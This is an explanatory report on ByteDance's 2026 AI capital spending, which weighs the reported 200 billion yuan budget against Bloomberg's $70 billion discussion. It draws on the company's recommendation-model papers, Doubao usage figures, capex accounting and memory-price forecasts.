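# ByteDance's 2026 AI capital spending: the 200 billion yuan budget and the $70 billion discussion

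## ByteDance and its need for computing

In May 2026, two news organisations reported what ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, would spend that year on chips, servers and buildings for artificial intelligence. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), published in the South China Morning Post on 9 May, put the planned spending at more than 200 billion yuan, about $30 billion. *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (Bloomberg, 2026), published on 27 May, reported that the company was discussing spending as much as $70 billion. ByteDance publishes no accounts, so outsiders cannot look up which figure is more accurate.

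### The company and its American arrangement

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance in 2012 in Beijing, where it still has its headquarters. Its shares are not listed on any stock exchange. Its first big product was Toutiao, an app that picks news stories for each reader. ByteDance then applied the same idea to short videos with Douyin, launched in China in 2016, and TikTok, the version for other countries, launched in 2017. Douyin still brings in most of the revenue. Business outside China, mainly TikTok, made up more than 30% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from about 25% in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying an American report.

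TikTok's US operation has had a separate ownership structure since 22 January 2026. ByteDance keeps 19.9% of a new joint venture, while the investment firm Silver Lake, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15% each, according to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors were to take a further 30.1%, as Fortune reported in *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (2025). The venture is responsible for American users' data, content moderation and the recommendation algorithm, which it retrains on US data and keeps in Oracle's cloud. US companies that ByteDance still owns continue to run advertising and e-commerce. MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026) also describes this division. At least some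 of the computing behind the American feed therefore happens on Oracle's machines and is presumably not included in ByteDance's own spending on servers.

### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the parameters to reduce them, often on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. Running the model, which engineers call "inference" or "serving", means using the parameters, without changing them, to process a user's request.

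Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, while the cost of running it grows with each request. For language models, this use is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a model with 20 billion active parameters does about 40 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. Twice as many tokens need about twice as many operations, and once its existing chips are busy, ByteDance has to buy or rent more, or get more work out of each one. It also needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, even if some sit idle at night.

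This distinction is less clear for recommendation systems, because their training never really ends, which makes it a daily running cost too. New videos, advertisements and tastes appear every day, and a model that stopped learning would be out of date within a month. *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance model that picks candidate advertisements for hundreds of millions of people a day and is built to learn from a continuous stream of fresh data as it does so.

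### Feeds and advertisements

When someone opens Douyin, software selects a set of candidate videos from an enormous pool. A ranking model then scores each one on how likely that person is to finish, like or skip it, and the app shows the highest-scoring videos. This has to happen before the user notices a delay, and it repeats every few swipes.

ByteDance's engineers have published extensively on these models, and their papers are the best first-hand evidence of why the company's older business needs so many chips. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *RankMixer*, used Douyin logs that grow by trillions of records a day and cover billions of user IDs and hundreds of millions of video IDs. They replaced a ranking model of 16 million parameters with one of about 1 billion, roughly 70 times larger. The new model did about 20 times as much arithmetic per batch of requests, but its response time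 was 14.3 milliseconds, against 14.5 for the old one, and it cost no more to serve.

Their explanation is a formula:

latency = (parameters × operations per parameter) ÷ (utilisation × peak chip speed)

The number of parameters rose 70-fold, but the new design needed 3.6 times fewer operations per parameter, so total operations rose about 20-fold. Utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic capacity that the model uses, rose tenfold, from 4.5% to 45%, and a switch to lower-precision numbers doubled the chips' peak speed. Together, these two changes let each chip do about 20 times as much work in the same time, so the total chip time needed stayed roughly the same.

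This result suggests that a bigger model doesn't always mean a bigger bill, but most of the saving came from fixing very poor utilisation, which a company can do only once. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that utilisation in the core of Douyin's advertising model had reached 60% by February 2026, so even a perfect design could gain less than a factor of 1.7 from that source. Meanwhile, the advertising model had grown from 1 billion parameters to 7 billion. In the paper's e-commerce tests, going from about 500 million parameters to 4.6 billion raised the arithmetic per batch sevenfold. The team also found other savings. A version that activates only half its parameters for any one request matched the full one, and 8-bit numbers made serving 1.7 times faster. Still, the easy savings seem to be over. In *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (2025), ByteDance engineers gave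 Douyin's recommender much more of each user's history and estimated a net rise of about 17% in computing costs, which they considered acceptable given the gains.

The larger ranking model that Zhu and colleagues built raised the time people spent in Douyin by about 1%, and its advertising version raised a measure of value to advertisers by 3.9%. Jiang and colleagues increased live-stream shopping orders by 1.7%. These gains explain ByteDance's demand for computing power, because even small percentages matter in an app with hundreds of millions of daily users. The figures come from ByteDance's own live experiments, though, and none of the papers gives the total number of chips in use, so they don't show how large that demand is.

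### Doubao, Seedance and Volcano Engine

The newer demand comes from generative AI. Doubao is the name of both a chatbot with some 345 million monthly users and the family of language models it runs on. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm, sells other businesses access to the Doubao models and to Seedance, a model that generates video, and charges by usage.

Doubao's models were handling more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier and a thousand times as many as at their launch in May 2024, according to TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026). By June the figure was 180 trillion, more than ten times that of a year before, as TMTPost reported in *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026). Both figures come from Volcano Engine, which has an interest in reporting high usage,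 and the accounts of them don't quite agree. According to KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*, usage rose 50% to 180 trillion from the end of 2025. But if usage doubled to 120 trillion in the first quarter, it was about 60 trillion at the end of 2025 and tripled by June. KrASIA's starting date is probably wrong, since a 50% rise fits the months from March to June.

Tan Dai, Volcano Engine's president, attributed the growth to AI video and AI agents. Both need a lot of computing. A video model has to generate many frames for even a few seconds of video. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, calling the language model at each one, so a single instruction can use far more tokens than a chat reply. ByteDance has been encouraging both uses. Cheng (2026), in *ByteDance-backed Volcano Engine says Doubao model hits 120t daily tokens*, reported that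 Volcano Engine had opened Seedance 2.0 to corporate customers and was setting up a Chinese mirror site for ClawHub, part of the open-source agent project OpenClaw.

However, token counts are a poor measure of how many chips are needed. A small model uses far less computing per token than a large one, and engineers keep finding ways to reduce the computing both require, so a tenfold rise in tokens over a year doesn't imply a tenfold rise in hardware.

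### What counts as capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as servers and buildings. Accountants spread the cost over the asset's expected life and call each year's share depreciation. If a company pays $50,000 up front for a server it expects to use for five years, depreciation reduces its profit by $10,000 in each of those years.

The same arithmetic applies at ByteDance's scale. If the company spent its entire 200 billion yuan budget on servers with a five-year life, it would pay out 200 billion yuan in cash, and depreciation would reduce its profit by 40 billion yuan in each of the five years. The actual annual charge would be somewhat smaller and spread over a longer period, because some of the money would go on buildings, which last longer. A company's profit can therefore look healthier than its cash position during a spending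 surge, and the charges continue after the buying stops.

Capex also leaves out much of the cost of AI, including electricity, engineers' salaries and, usually, the fees for using another company's chips over a network. Those fees reduce profit in the year the customer uses the chips. Two companies with the same amount of computing can therefore report very different capex if one buys its chips and the other rents them.

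### What is inside an AI data centre

The equipment falls into five groups:

- accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic of AI models. Most are general-purpose GPUs of the kind Nvidia sells, and some are ASICs, chips that engineers design for one customer or one task. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit right beside the processor;
- the servers that hold the accelerators, with ordinary processors, working memory (DRAM) and storage drives;
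- network switches and cabling fast enough to let thousands of chips work on one model;
- transformers, batteries and backup generators;
- cooling equipment, the building and the land.

Memory speed can limit how fast a ranking model runs. Jiang and colleagues timed the parts of their ranking model and found that one type of layer took up 89% of the time in training and 98% in serving. Training was limited by the speed of the chip's arithmetic, while serving was limited by how fast the chip could fetch numbers from memory. A processor with faster arithmetic but the same memory would have sped up serving very little.

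AI processors are the largest expense. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had set aside about 85 billion yuan for them, or 53% of a preliminary 2026 plan of 160 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). A year earlier, analysts at the brokerage Zheshang Securities had forecast a similar split for 2025, with 90 billion of 160 billion yuan going to "computing power" and the rest to infrastructure including data centres, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Neither account breaks down the remainder. It is unlikely to be mostly for buildings in China, since ByteDance rents nearly all of its data-centre space there and the landlord normally pays for the building shell. It more likely covers networks, ordinary servers and sites abroad.

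### Earlier spending, and how outsiders know about it

Zheshang's analysts estimated that ByteDance invested 80 billion yuan, about $11 billion, in 2024, compared with a combined 100 billion yuan for Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, three of its largest Chinese competitors. For 2025, the Financial Times reported a figure of about 150 billion yuan, according to SiliconANGLE, which would be nearly double the 2024 estimate. Zheshang's forecast for 2025 was only about 7% higher than the reported figure. This gives the analysts' estimates some support, although the reported figure comes from unnamed people, not audited accounts.

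Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are listed companies and have to publish their accounts, so anyone can add up what they spend in a quarter. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) did this for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They had to leave out ByteDance because it files nothing comparable, though they believe it spends more than any of the three.

That leaves two kinds of evidence. One is anonymous sources inside or close to the company. Feng had two for the 200 billion yuan figure, and Bloomberg attributed its $70 billion figure to "people familiar with the matter". Even a basic figure like ByteDance's profit for the first half of 2026 came from three unnamed people, in The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, and ByteDance did not comment on it. Such sources may well have seen a real document, but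 a reader can't tell whether it was a final budget or one option among several, or which costs it included.

Analysts also estimate ByteDance's computing capacity from outside the company. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data-centre sites, worked out who occupies them, and estimated that ByteDance accounts for roughly a fifth of the country's delivered capacity. This method doesn't depend on leaks, but it can't be used to determine what a tenant paid for the chips inside. By their reckoning, published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

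Spending plans can also sound more certain when other outlets repeat them. Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance was "discussing" spending $70 billion. Within days, Asia Tech Review reported in *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* (2026) that the company had "committed" to that amount.

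## What the two reported figures measure

Feng's report of 200 billion yuan was about a budget that ByteDance had already raised, while Bloomberg's report of $70 billion was about an increase that the company was still considering. The two figures became public eighteen days apart. Feng's sources also compared their figure with an older plan, which the Financial Times had reported in December 2025.

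### The December plan: 160 billion yuan

Two people familiar with ByteDance's plans gave the Financial Times the preliminary figure of 160 billion yuan for 2026, including the 85 billion for AI processors. Reuters converted the total to $22.7 billion in *ByteDance plans to spend $23b towards AI infrastructure in 2026* and said it could not immediately verify the report.

The plan was provisional partly because ByteDance didn't know which chips it would be able to buy. The American company Nvidia could sell its H200 chips in China only if the US and Chinese governments both agreed. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance might spend more on chips if the restrictions eased.

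It is hard to tell how much more. *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, an account of the same report in Hong Kong's The Standard, mentions an expected purchase of 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each. That comes to $400 million, less than 2% of the plan. But *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*, from GMT8 Press, cites a separate Reuters report that ByteDance would spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could get the H200. That is more than the entire 85 billion yuan for processors, and would buy about 700,000 chips at the same price. The 160 billion yuan may therefore have left out a very large order that ByteDance would place if it could get the chips.

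It is also unclear how strictly the sources used the term "capital expenditure". A machine-written digest accompanying Caixin's March article *In Depth* (2026) describes nearly 160 billion yuan as ByteDance's whole AI budget for the year. More than half is for chips, 20 billion yuan is for improving language models and applications, and 5 billion is for research and recruiting specialists. If the digest is accurate, at least some of the 160 billion yuan was for running costs rather than capex, though the two smaller items together make up only about a sixth of the total.

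### The May reports

On 9 May, Feng reported that ByteDance had raised its "planned capital expenditure this year to more than 200 billion yuan". The two sources described this as an increase of at least 25% on the 160 billion yuan plan. One of them attributed the increase to higher memory chip prices and the company's growing commitment to AI.

The percentage is correct, but it compares the new budget with the December plan. The new budget is about 33% higher than the 150 billion yuan that the Financial Times reported for 2025. The December plan was less than 7% higher, so four-fifths of the planned growth over 2025 came from the revision.

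Bloomberg's report of 27 May gave a much larger sum, but more tentatively. ByteDance was "considering" raising its capital spending to more than double the previous year's, and was "discussing expenditures of as much as $70 billion this year" on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Asia Tech Review, relaying the same report, gave a range of 400 to 500 billion yuan, or $59 billion to $74 billion. The $70 billion therefore seems to be a rounded figure from the upper part of a range in yuan, and is not precise to within a few billion dollars. *ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, a stock-news summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the figures are preliminary and that ByteDance reviews them every quarter. This detail is second-hand, but it is consistent with the plan having already changed once in five months.

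Bloomberg also reported a possible $100 billion for 2027, which is even less certain. ByteDance had discussed this amount on condition that the economy and its business stayed in good shape, according to 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), a Chinese account of a later Bloomberg story. That is about 680 billion yuan, 43% more than the $70 billion still under discussion for 2026.

When Bloomberg repeated the $70 billion figure in an August story about a bank loan, a ByteDance spokesperson did not comment, according to 鞭牛士Bianews. The information about the company's 2026 plans came from two anonymous sources cited by the Financial Times, although SiliconANGLE wrote in December that ByteDance had "revealed" the plans.

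The table converts the figures at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, close to the rate behind Bloomberg's range.

| Figure | Billion yuan | Billion dollars | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 spending, Financial Times | 150 | 22 | Reported outlay |
| 2025 spending, Bloomberg | 170 | 25 | Reported outlay |
| 2026, Financial Times, December | 160 | 23.5 | Preliminary plan |
| 2026, Feng, 9 May | more than 200 | more than 29 | Budget |
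| 2026, Bloomberg, 27 May | up to 476 | up to 70 | Discussion |
| 2027, Bloomberg | 680 | 100 | Discussion, with conditions |

At this rate, $70 billion is about 2.4 times the budget that Feng reported. The choice of rate makes little difference. The yuan rose during the year, from about 7.04 to the dollar in Reuters' December story to about 6.7 in September, when 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, converted a $29.6 billion loan to 198.6 billion yuan. The rise increases the dollar value of a 200 billion yuan budget from $28.4 billion to $29.9 billion, still far below $70 billion.

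### Two figures for 2025

The reports also differ on spending in 2025. The Financial Times put it at 150 billion yuan. Bloomberg put it at about $25 billion, according to Asia Tech Review. At the December exchange rate, 150 billion yuan is $21.3 billion, so Bloomberg's figure is about 17% higher. The two figures would match only at 6 yuan to the dollar, far below the actual rate.

A difference in scope could explain this. Zhang and Xing, in *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*, described the 150 billion yuan as investment in AI infrastructure, whereas Bloomberg compared the $70 billion with the previous year's "capital spending", which could also include offices, warehouses and other equipment. A company of ByteDance's size could plausibly spend about 26 billion yuan on these. Timing could also explain it. The Financial Times published its figure before the year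 ended, and higher spending in the last few weeks or late invoices could have raised the final total.

Bloomberg's sources seem to have used the higher figure of $25 billion. Seventy billion dollars is 2.8 times that, which fits the phrase "more than double". It is 3.2 times 150 billion yuan, which a reporter would probably have called "triple". Feng's budget is a rise of 33% on 150 billion yuan but only about 18% on 170 billion, so growth rates for ByteDance's spending are more reliable when the figures for both years come from the same report.

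### Mistaken versions of the $70 billion

Several mistaken versions of Bloomberg's figure are also circulating. The largest that looks credible is $89 billion, from *ByteDance Weighs Up to $89 Billion AI Investment* (2026), an apparently machine-written stock commentary that looks more official than it is because it was posted on a Californian government web domain. The amount is almost certainly in Singapore dollars. In September, 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) gave the $29.6 billion loan as 37.6 billion Singapore dollars, or 1.27 to the US dollar. At that rate, $70 billion is 88.9 billion Singapore dollars. Somebody presumably copied the figure from a Singaporean headline and mislabelled it as US dollars.

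A figure of "$700 billion" has an extra zero and should be $70 billion. Spending $700 billion would put ByteDance alone close to the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which total as much as $725 billion.

Two other mistakes concern the year. Feedbagel's *ByteDance Considers Up to $70 Billion in AI Infrastructure Spending for 2025* assigns the money to 2025, which cannot be right, because Bloomberg used 2025 as the base for comparison. Simonetta's *ByteDance ready to invest USD 70 billion in data centres and AI*, in the Italian business press, wrongly spreads the $70 billion over 2026 and 2027. That would be about $35 billion, or 238 billion yuan, a year, which would fit "more than 200 billion yuan" and remove the conflict between the two May reports.

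Bloomberg gave the $70 billion figure for "this year". A two-year total of $70 billion would also be inconsistent with a possible $100 billion for 2027 alone. Simonetta's article cites Bloomberg's sources and none of its own, so the two-year version looks like a misreading, perhaps a blend of the 2026 and 2027 figures.

Asia Tech Review's newsletter reported the discussion as a commitment. It also changed Bloomberg's "as much as" $70 billion to "more than", which is equally important because it presents the maximum ByteDance might spend as a minimum.

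### Can both figures be right?

The gap between 200 billion and 476 billion yuan is 276 billion yuan, or about $41 billion, which is more than Feng's budget itself. Even the bottom of Bloomberg's range, 400 billion yuan, is twice that budget, so any explanation of the difference has to account for at least 200 billion yuan.

The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because any amount between "more than 200 billion yuan" and "as much as $70 billion" satisfies both. But that doesn't explain why they are so far apart. Someone who knew that the budget was 400 billion yuan would not usually call it "more than 200 billion", and Feng's sources gave the increase as "at least 25 per cent", which suggests a budget not far above 200 billion yuan.

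The two figures may differ in scope, with Feng's covering only AI infrastructure and Bloomberg's covering all capital spending. The two figures for 2025 support this a little, since the higher one may well have the broader scope, but they also show that scope would explain little of the 2026 gap. If total capital spending exceeded AI capital spending by 17% in 2026, the same as the gap between the 2025 figures, a 200 billion yuan AI budget would mean about 235 billion yuan in total. That is still more than 160 billion yuan below the bottom of Bloomberg's range. Bloomberg also tied the $70 billion to data centres and "other AI infrastructure", so its figure may not have a broader scope at all.

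**Geography.** Feng's sources gave a figure in yuan and Feng stressed domestic chips, while Bloomberg gave a figure in dollars and mentioned ByteDance's wish to challenge American companies abroad. These differences could suggest that the smaller figure covers China and the larger one the whole world. ByteDance does spend heavily outside China. Asia Tech Review mentions data centres in Finland and a further $25 billion commitment for TikTok in Southeast Asia.

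However, this explanation would require ByteDance to spend more outside China in 2026 than inside it, and most of its data-centre capacity is in China. Everlyn and colleagues put China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. ByteDance's share of roughly a fifth would be about 5 gigawatts. The same researchers expect overseas leasing by all the large Chinese cloud companies to double between 2026 and 2029 and approach 4 gigawatts, which implies a combined total of about 2 gigawatts now. The comparison is rough because ByteDance also owns some sites abroad, and the chips there may be more expensive. Still, even if the entire $25 billion for Southeast Asia were capital expenditure in 2026, which is unlikely for a commitment of that size, it would account for only about three-fifths of the gap.

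Feng's wording is also a problem for this explanation. Feng said ByteDance had given domestic chips a "proportionally larger" part of the budget, which implies that the rest included foreign chips. A China-only budget would have had limited use for foreign chips in May, when Beijing had not yet let companies import the H200. Feng also compared the new budget directly with the Financial Times' figure of 160 billion yuan, which none of the accounts of that report restricts to China.

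A company can order chips in one year and pay for most of them in the next. It can also pay in advance for equipment or services that don't appear in its capital spending until later, if ever. One newsroom might have heard how much cash ByteDance expected to pay in 2026, while the other heard the value of the contracts it expected to sign.

A difference of this size has a precedent at Tencent. Its disclosures for the second quarter of 2026 include about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which it counted in operating cash flow rather than in its 59 billion yuan of capex, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Adding the prepayments raises the total by 86%. The same ratio would turn a 200 billion yuan budget into about 370 billion, not far short of Bloomberg's range. But this is one quarter at another company, and a rush of prepayments in one quarter is weak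 evidence about a full year. Bloomberg's sources also spoke of "expenditures" this year, a word that doesn't usually refer to orders.

**A proposal to replace the budget.** The remaining possibility is that ByteDance had a budget of just over 200 billion yuan and, by late May, was discussing whether to more than double it. This explanation doesn't assume that either report used a definition it left unstated. Feng wrote of a plan and Bloomberg of a discussion, and a company can have both at once. The information in each report could also be older than the report itself. Feng's sources could have been describing a budget that ByteDance settled in April, and Bloomberg's a meeting in the last week of May.

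The speed of the change is the main reason to doubt this. ByteDance had taken about five months to move from 160 billion to 200 billion yuan, and would then have started considering at least 400 billion within weeks. An ordinary budget review doesn't usually produce a jump like that, but a sudden change in what the company expected to be able to buy might. The 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips would be an obvious candidate. Even if all of it came on top of Feng's budget, the total would be only 300 billion yuan, so ByteDance would have needed other reasons as well, such as a much higher forecast of demand for its models.

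ByteDance's borrowing lends some support to this explanation. In June, the company began talks with banks about a loan of around $20 billion, which would be its largest from outside China. Having earned roughly $50 billion the year before, it would have little need to borrow so much for a $30 billion budget. But Outlook Business' *TikTok Parent ByteDance Eyes Record $20 Bn Loan for AI Expansion* noted that it was unclear how the company would use the money, and part of its previous loan had gone to refinancing an older one.

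The most likely explanation is that the $70 billion figure was a proposal under discussion, mainly because this fits the wording of both reports. Differences in scope probably account for a small part of the gap. The explanations based on geography and payment dates are conjecture, since neither Feng nor Bloomberg drew such a distinction. If ByteDance had both a budget and a proposal, both reports were accurate when they appeared, and its 2026 spending depends largely on whether its managers adopted the proposal and how much of it they could carry out before the end of the year.

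### Reports after May

Later coverage doesn't settle whether they did. On 19 August, 鞭牛士Bianews' account of Bloomberg's loan story still described ByteDance as "considering" an increase to $70 billion. The outlet used the same verb on 3 September, as did 丁 three days later, and Forkast called the figure preliminary. If ByteDance was still deciding whether to double its annual budget in September, with two-thirds of the year gone, it would have had trouble spending the money by December.

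But that may read too much into one verb. News agencies often reuse a background sentence from one story to the next, and these accounts all appear to repeat what Bloomberg wrote in May. So they are weak evidence that the discussion was still open, and no evidence that ByteDance had rejected the increase.

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, went further on 17 September by referring to ByteDance's "upgraded capex plan". Its analysts expected China's spending on AI infrastructure to rise by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan, and called ByteDance's plan the largest contributor to the increase. ByteDance is not among the thirteen companies they list as their sample, but the remark implies that the total includes it.

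Their totals hint at which figure they had in mind. A 103% rise to 932 billion yuan is an increase of about 473 billion, and ByteDance would have supplied only 50 billion of that if it had gone from 150 billion to 200 billion yuan. Everlyn and colleagues calculated that the combined capex of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu more than doubled to $20 billion in the second quarter alone. Those three companies therefore added more than $10 billion, or about 67 billion yuan, in three months, so at least one of them must have added over 22 billion yuan. Over a full year, an extra 50 billion yuan would probably not have made ByteDance the largest contributor.

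So Rhodium's analysts probably assumed a figure well above 200 billion yuan. But they may well have taken it from Bloomberg's report, in which case their estimate repeats the $70 billion figure without confirming it. Press coverage has since repeated the totals. *China’s AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), published on 21 November, gave the 932 billion yuan as the expected spending of the thirteen listed companies that Rhodium surveyed, which do not include ByteDance.

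ByteDance's profit for the first half of 2026 doesn't show which budget it was following, because depreciation spreads the cost of servers over several years. The Information reported in September that net profit for the half-year had fallen by a single-digit percentage, to $20 billion, as the company put more money into AI. Suppose ByteDance bought servers with a five-year life at an even pace from January to June. On average they would have been in use for three months by the end of June, so ByteDance would have charged one-twentieth of their cost against its profit. At an annual rate of $30 billion, it would have bought $15 billion of servers and charged $0.75 billion. At $70 billion, it would have bought $35 billion and charged $1.75 billion. The $1 billion difference is 5% of the half-year's profit, and a change in advertising sales, salaries or marketing could easily hide it.

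## How much of the increase is higher memory prices

One of Feng's sources said ByteDance raised its budget from 160 billion to more than 200 billion yuan both to buy more equipment and because equipment had become more expensive, but didn't say how much each contributed. A rough estimate based on published memory prices is that higher memory prices account for about two-thirds of the extra 40 billion yuan, and possibly all of it.

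### Why memory became scarce

An AI server uses three kinds of memory. DRAM is its working memory and loses its contents when the power goes off. HBM is stacked DRAM that sits beside the accelerator and has so many connections that it moves data many times faster than ordinary DRAM. NAND flash, used in solid-state drives (SSDs), is slower but keeps its contents without power, so it holds training data and copies of finished models.

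To produce a token, an accelerator must read the model's active parameters from HBM, along with intermediate results from the conversation, which take up more memory as the conversation gets longer. Agents also need ordinary DRAM because they run searches, code and other programs on general-purpose servers. *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes these servers as the main memory platform for agents.

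Manufacturers make HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same silicon wafers. A wafer yields fewer usable bits of HBM, because each chip needs room for vertical connections and one faulty layer can spoil a whole stack. If an HBM bit takes three times as much wafer as an ordinary one, a factory that moves 30% of its wafers to HBM loses 30% of its ordinary output and gains only a third as many bits of HBM. In May, TrendForce (2026) reported that HBM production was leaving less capacity for conventional DRAM.

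New factories take years to build, equip and bring to full output. TrendForce (2025) found in November that only Samsung and SK Hynix could expand their DRAM lines, and only slightly, because the industry was short of cleanroom space. Micron, the other large manufacturer, was waiting for a new American factory that would not open before 2027. Extra investment could therefore add very little supply in 2026.

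The DRAM shortfall is small. TrendForce put it at 1–2% of demand in 2026, while Pant (2026) expected 6.3% in *Forecast*, a report for the research firm Gartner. Prices rose far more than that, presumably because a company would rather pay several times the usual price for memory than leave an expensive server idle.

The research firm IDC estimates that AI customers have already secured about half of the available memory production capacity through long-term agreements and orders, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). IDC expects manufacturers to expand in 2028 and the shortage to ease somewhat in the second half of that year, though much of the new output will go to AI and server customers first. Phone and computer makers are getting less memory, and IDC expects both phone and computer shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026.

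### Prices since late 2025

Large buyers usually negotiate contract prices with memory manufacturers each quarter. TrendForce repeatedly raised its forecasts of these prices. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that conventional DRAM prices would rise 18–23% in the fourth quarter. They rose 45–50%, according to Evertiq (2026). TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026) then raised the forecast increase for the first quarter of 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%.

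The table continues the series with TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) for the second quarter, TrendForce's July forecast for the third, and the forecast in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) for the fourth. The index columns compound the midpoints of the ranges.

| Quarter | DRAM, change on previous quarter | DRAM index | NAND flash, change on previous quarter | NAND index |
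|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 100 | not given | 100 |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | 193 | +55–60% | 158 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | 309 | +70–75% | 272 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | 357 | +10–15% | 306 |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | 401 | +15–20% | 359 |

All the 2026 figures are forecasts, and those for at least the second quarter may be too high, as IDC's are 47% for DRAM and 63% for flash. But the totals for the year are close to TrendForce's August forecast in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) of cumulative rises of about 270% for server DRAM and 235% for data-centre SSDs.

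Because ByteDance buys throughout the year, it doesn't pay the year-end price for everything. If it bought the same amount of DRAM each quarter, it would pay an average of about 3.15 times the late-2025 price.

Waiting until 2027 would not have saved ByteDance money on DRAM. TrendForce expects prices to rise another 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) reported that DRAM contract prices may not fall broadly until early 2028, while flash could fall a year earlier. Some cloud companies began cutting orders for both in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), but others were ready to take the DRAM.

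### Splitting the increase

Let w be memory's share of the original bill and p the rise in its price. If nothing else changes in price, the same purchase costs 1 + wp times as much. A budget that is 25% larger therefore buys this multiple of the original volume:

volume = 1.25 ÷ (1 + wp)

If memory was 15% of the bill and its price doubled (w = 0.15 and p = 1), the same equipment would cost 15% more. A 25% larger budget would then buy 1.25 ÷ 1.15 = 1.087 times as much equipment, or about 9% more.

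This calculation assumes ByteDance drew up the 160 billion yuan plan at the old prices. Estimates of p vary with their date. In March, six weeks before Feng's report, Pant expected DRAM prices to average 125% higher in 2026 than in 2025. The quarterly figures above give an increase of 215%, measured from the end of 2025.

The best published clue to w is TrendForce's August estimate that DRAM and flash would make up 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026. That share is at 2026 prices, but the formula uses the share at the old prices. Of every 100 yuan spent in 2026, 47 would go on memory. At 3.15 times the old price, the same memory would have cost about 15 yuan before. The other 53 yuan stay the same, so the old total was 68 yuan and memory was 22% of it.

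A 47% share is consistent with the size of the memory market. Growth rates from TrendForce's August report and its May forecast, *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx*, imply total capital spending of about $920 billion by the largest cloud companies, of which 47% is about $430 billion. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory sales of $837 billion. The cloud companies would therefore account for about half of all memory spending, close to IDC's estimate of the share of capacity that AI customers have secured.

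| Memory's share of the December bill (w) | Rise in memory prices (p) | Cost of the December purchase, billion yuan | Volume that 200 billion yuan buys, compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 184 | 9% more |
| 15% | 125% | 190 | 5% more |
| 22% | 125% | 204 | 2% less |
| 22% | 215% | 236 | 15% less |

On TrendForce's figures, ByteDance could have raised its budget by a quarter and still ended up with less equipment than it planned in December. This probably overstates the effect of memory prices, because the calculation applies the DRAM increase to all memory, and flash prices rose somewhat less. HBM prices probably also rose less, since manufacturers tend to set them a year ahead, and TrendForce expects them to rise by 70–140% in 2027. Buyers with long contracts also avoided part of the increase.

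ByteDance's planners may also have expected some of the rise in memory prices. By 27 November 2025, nearly a month before the Financial Times reported the plan, TrendForce was forecasting the 45–50% rise for that quarter, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). If the planners had allowed for that rise and for TrendForce's original forecast of 55–60% in the first quarter, but for nothing after it, memory would have been nearly 31% of their bill, and its average price would have been double what they had assumed. The larger budget would then buy about 4% less than the plan, instead of 15% less.

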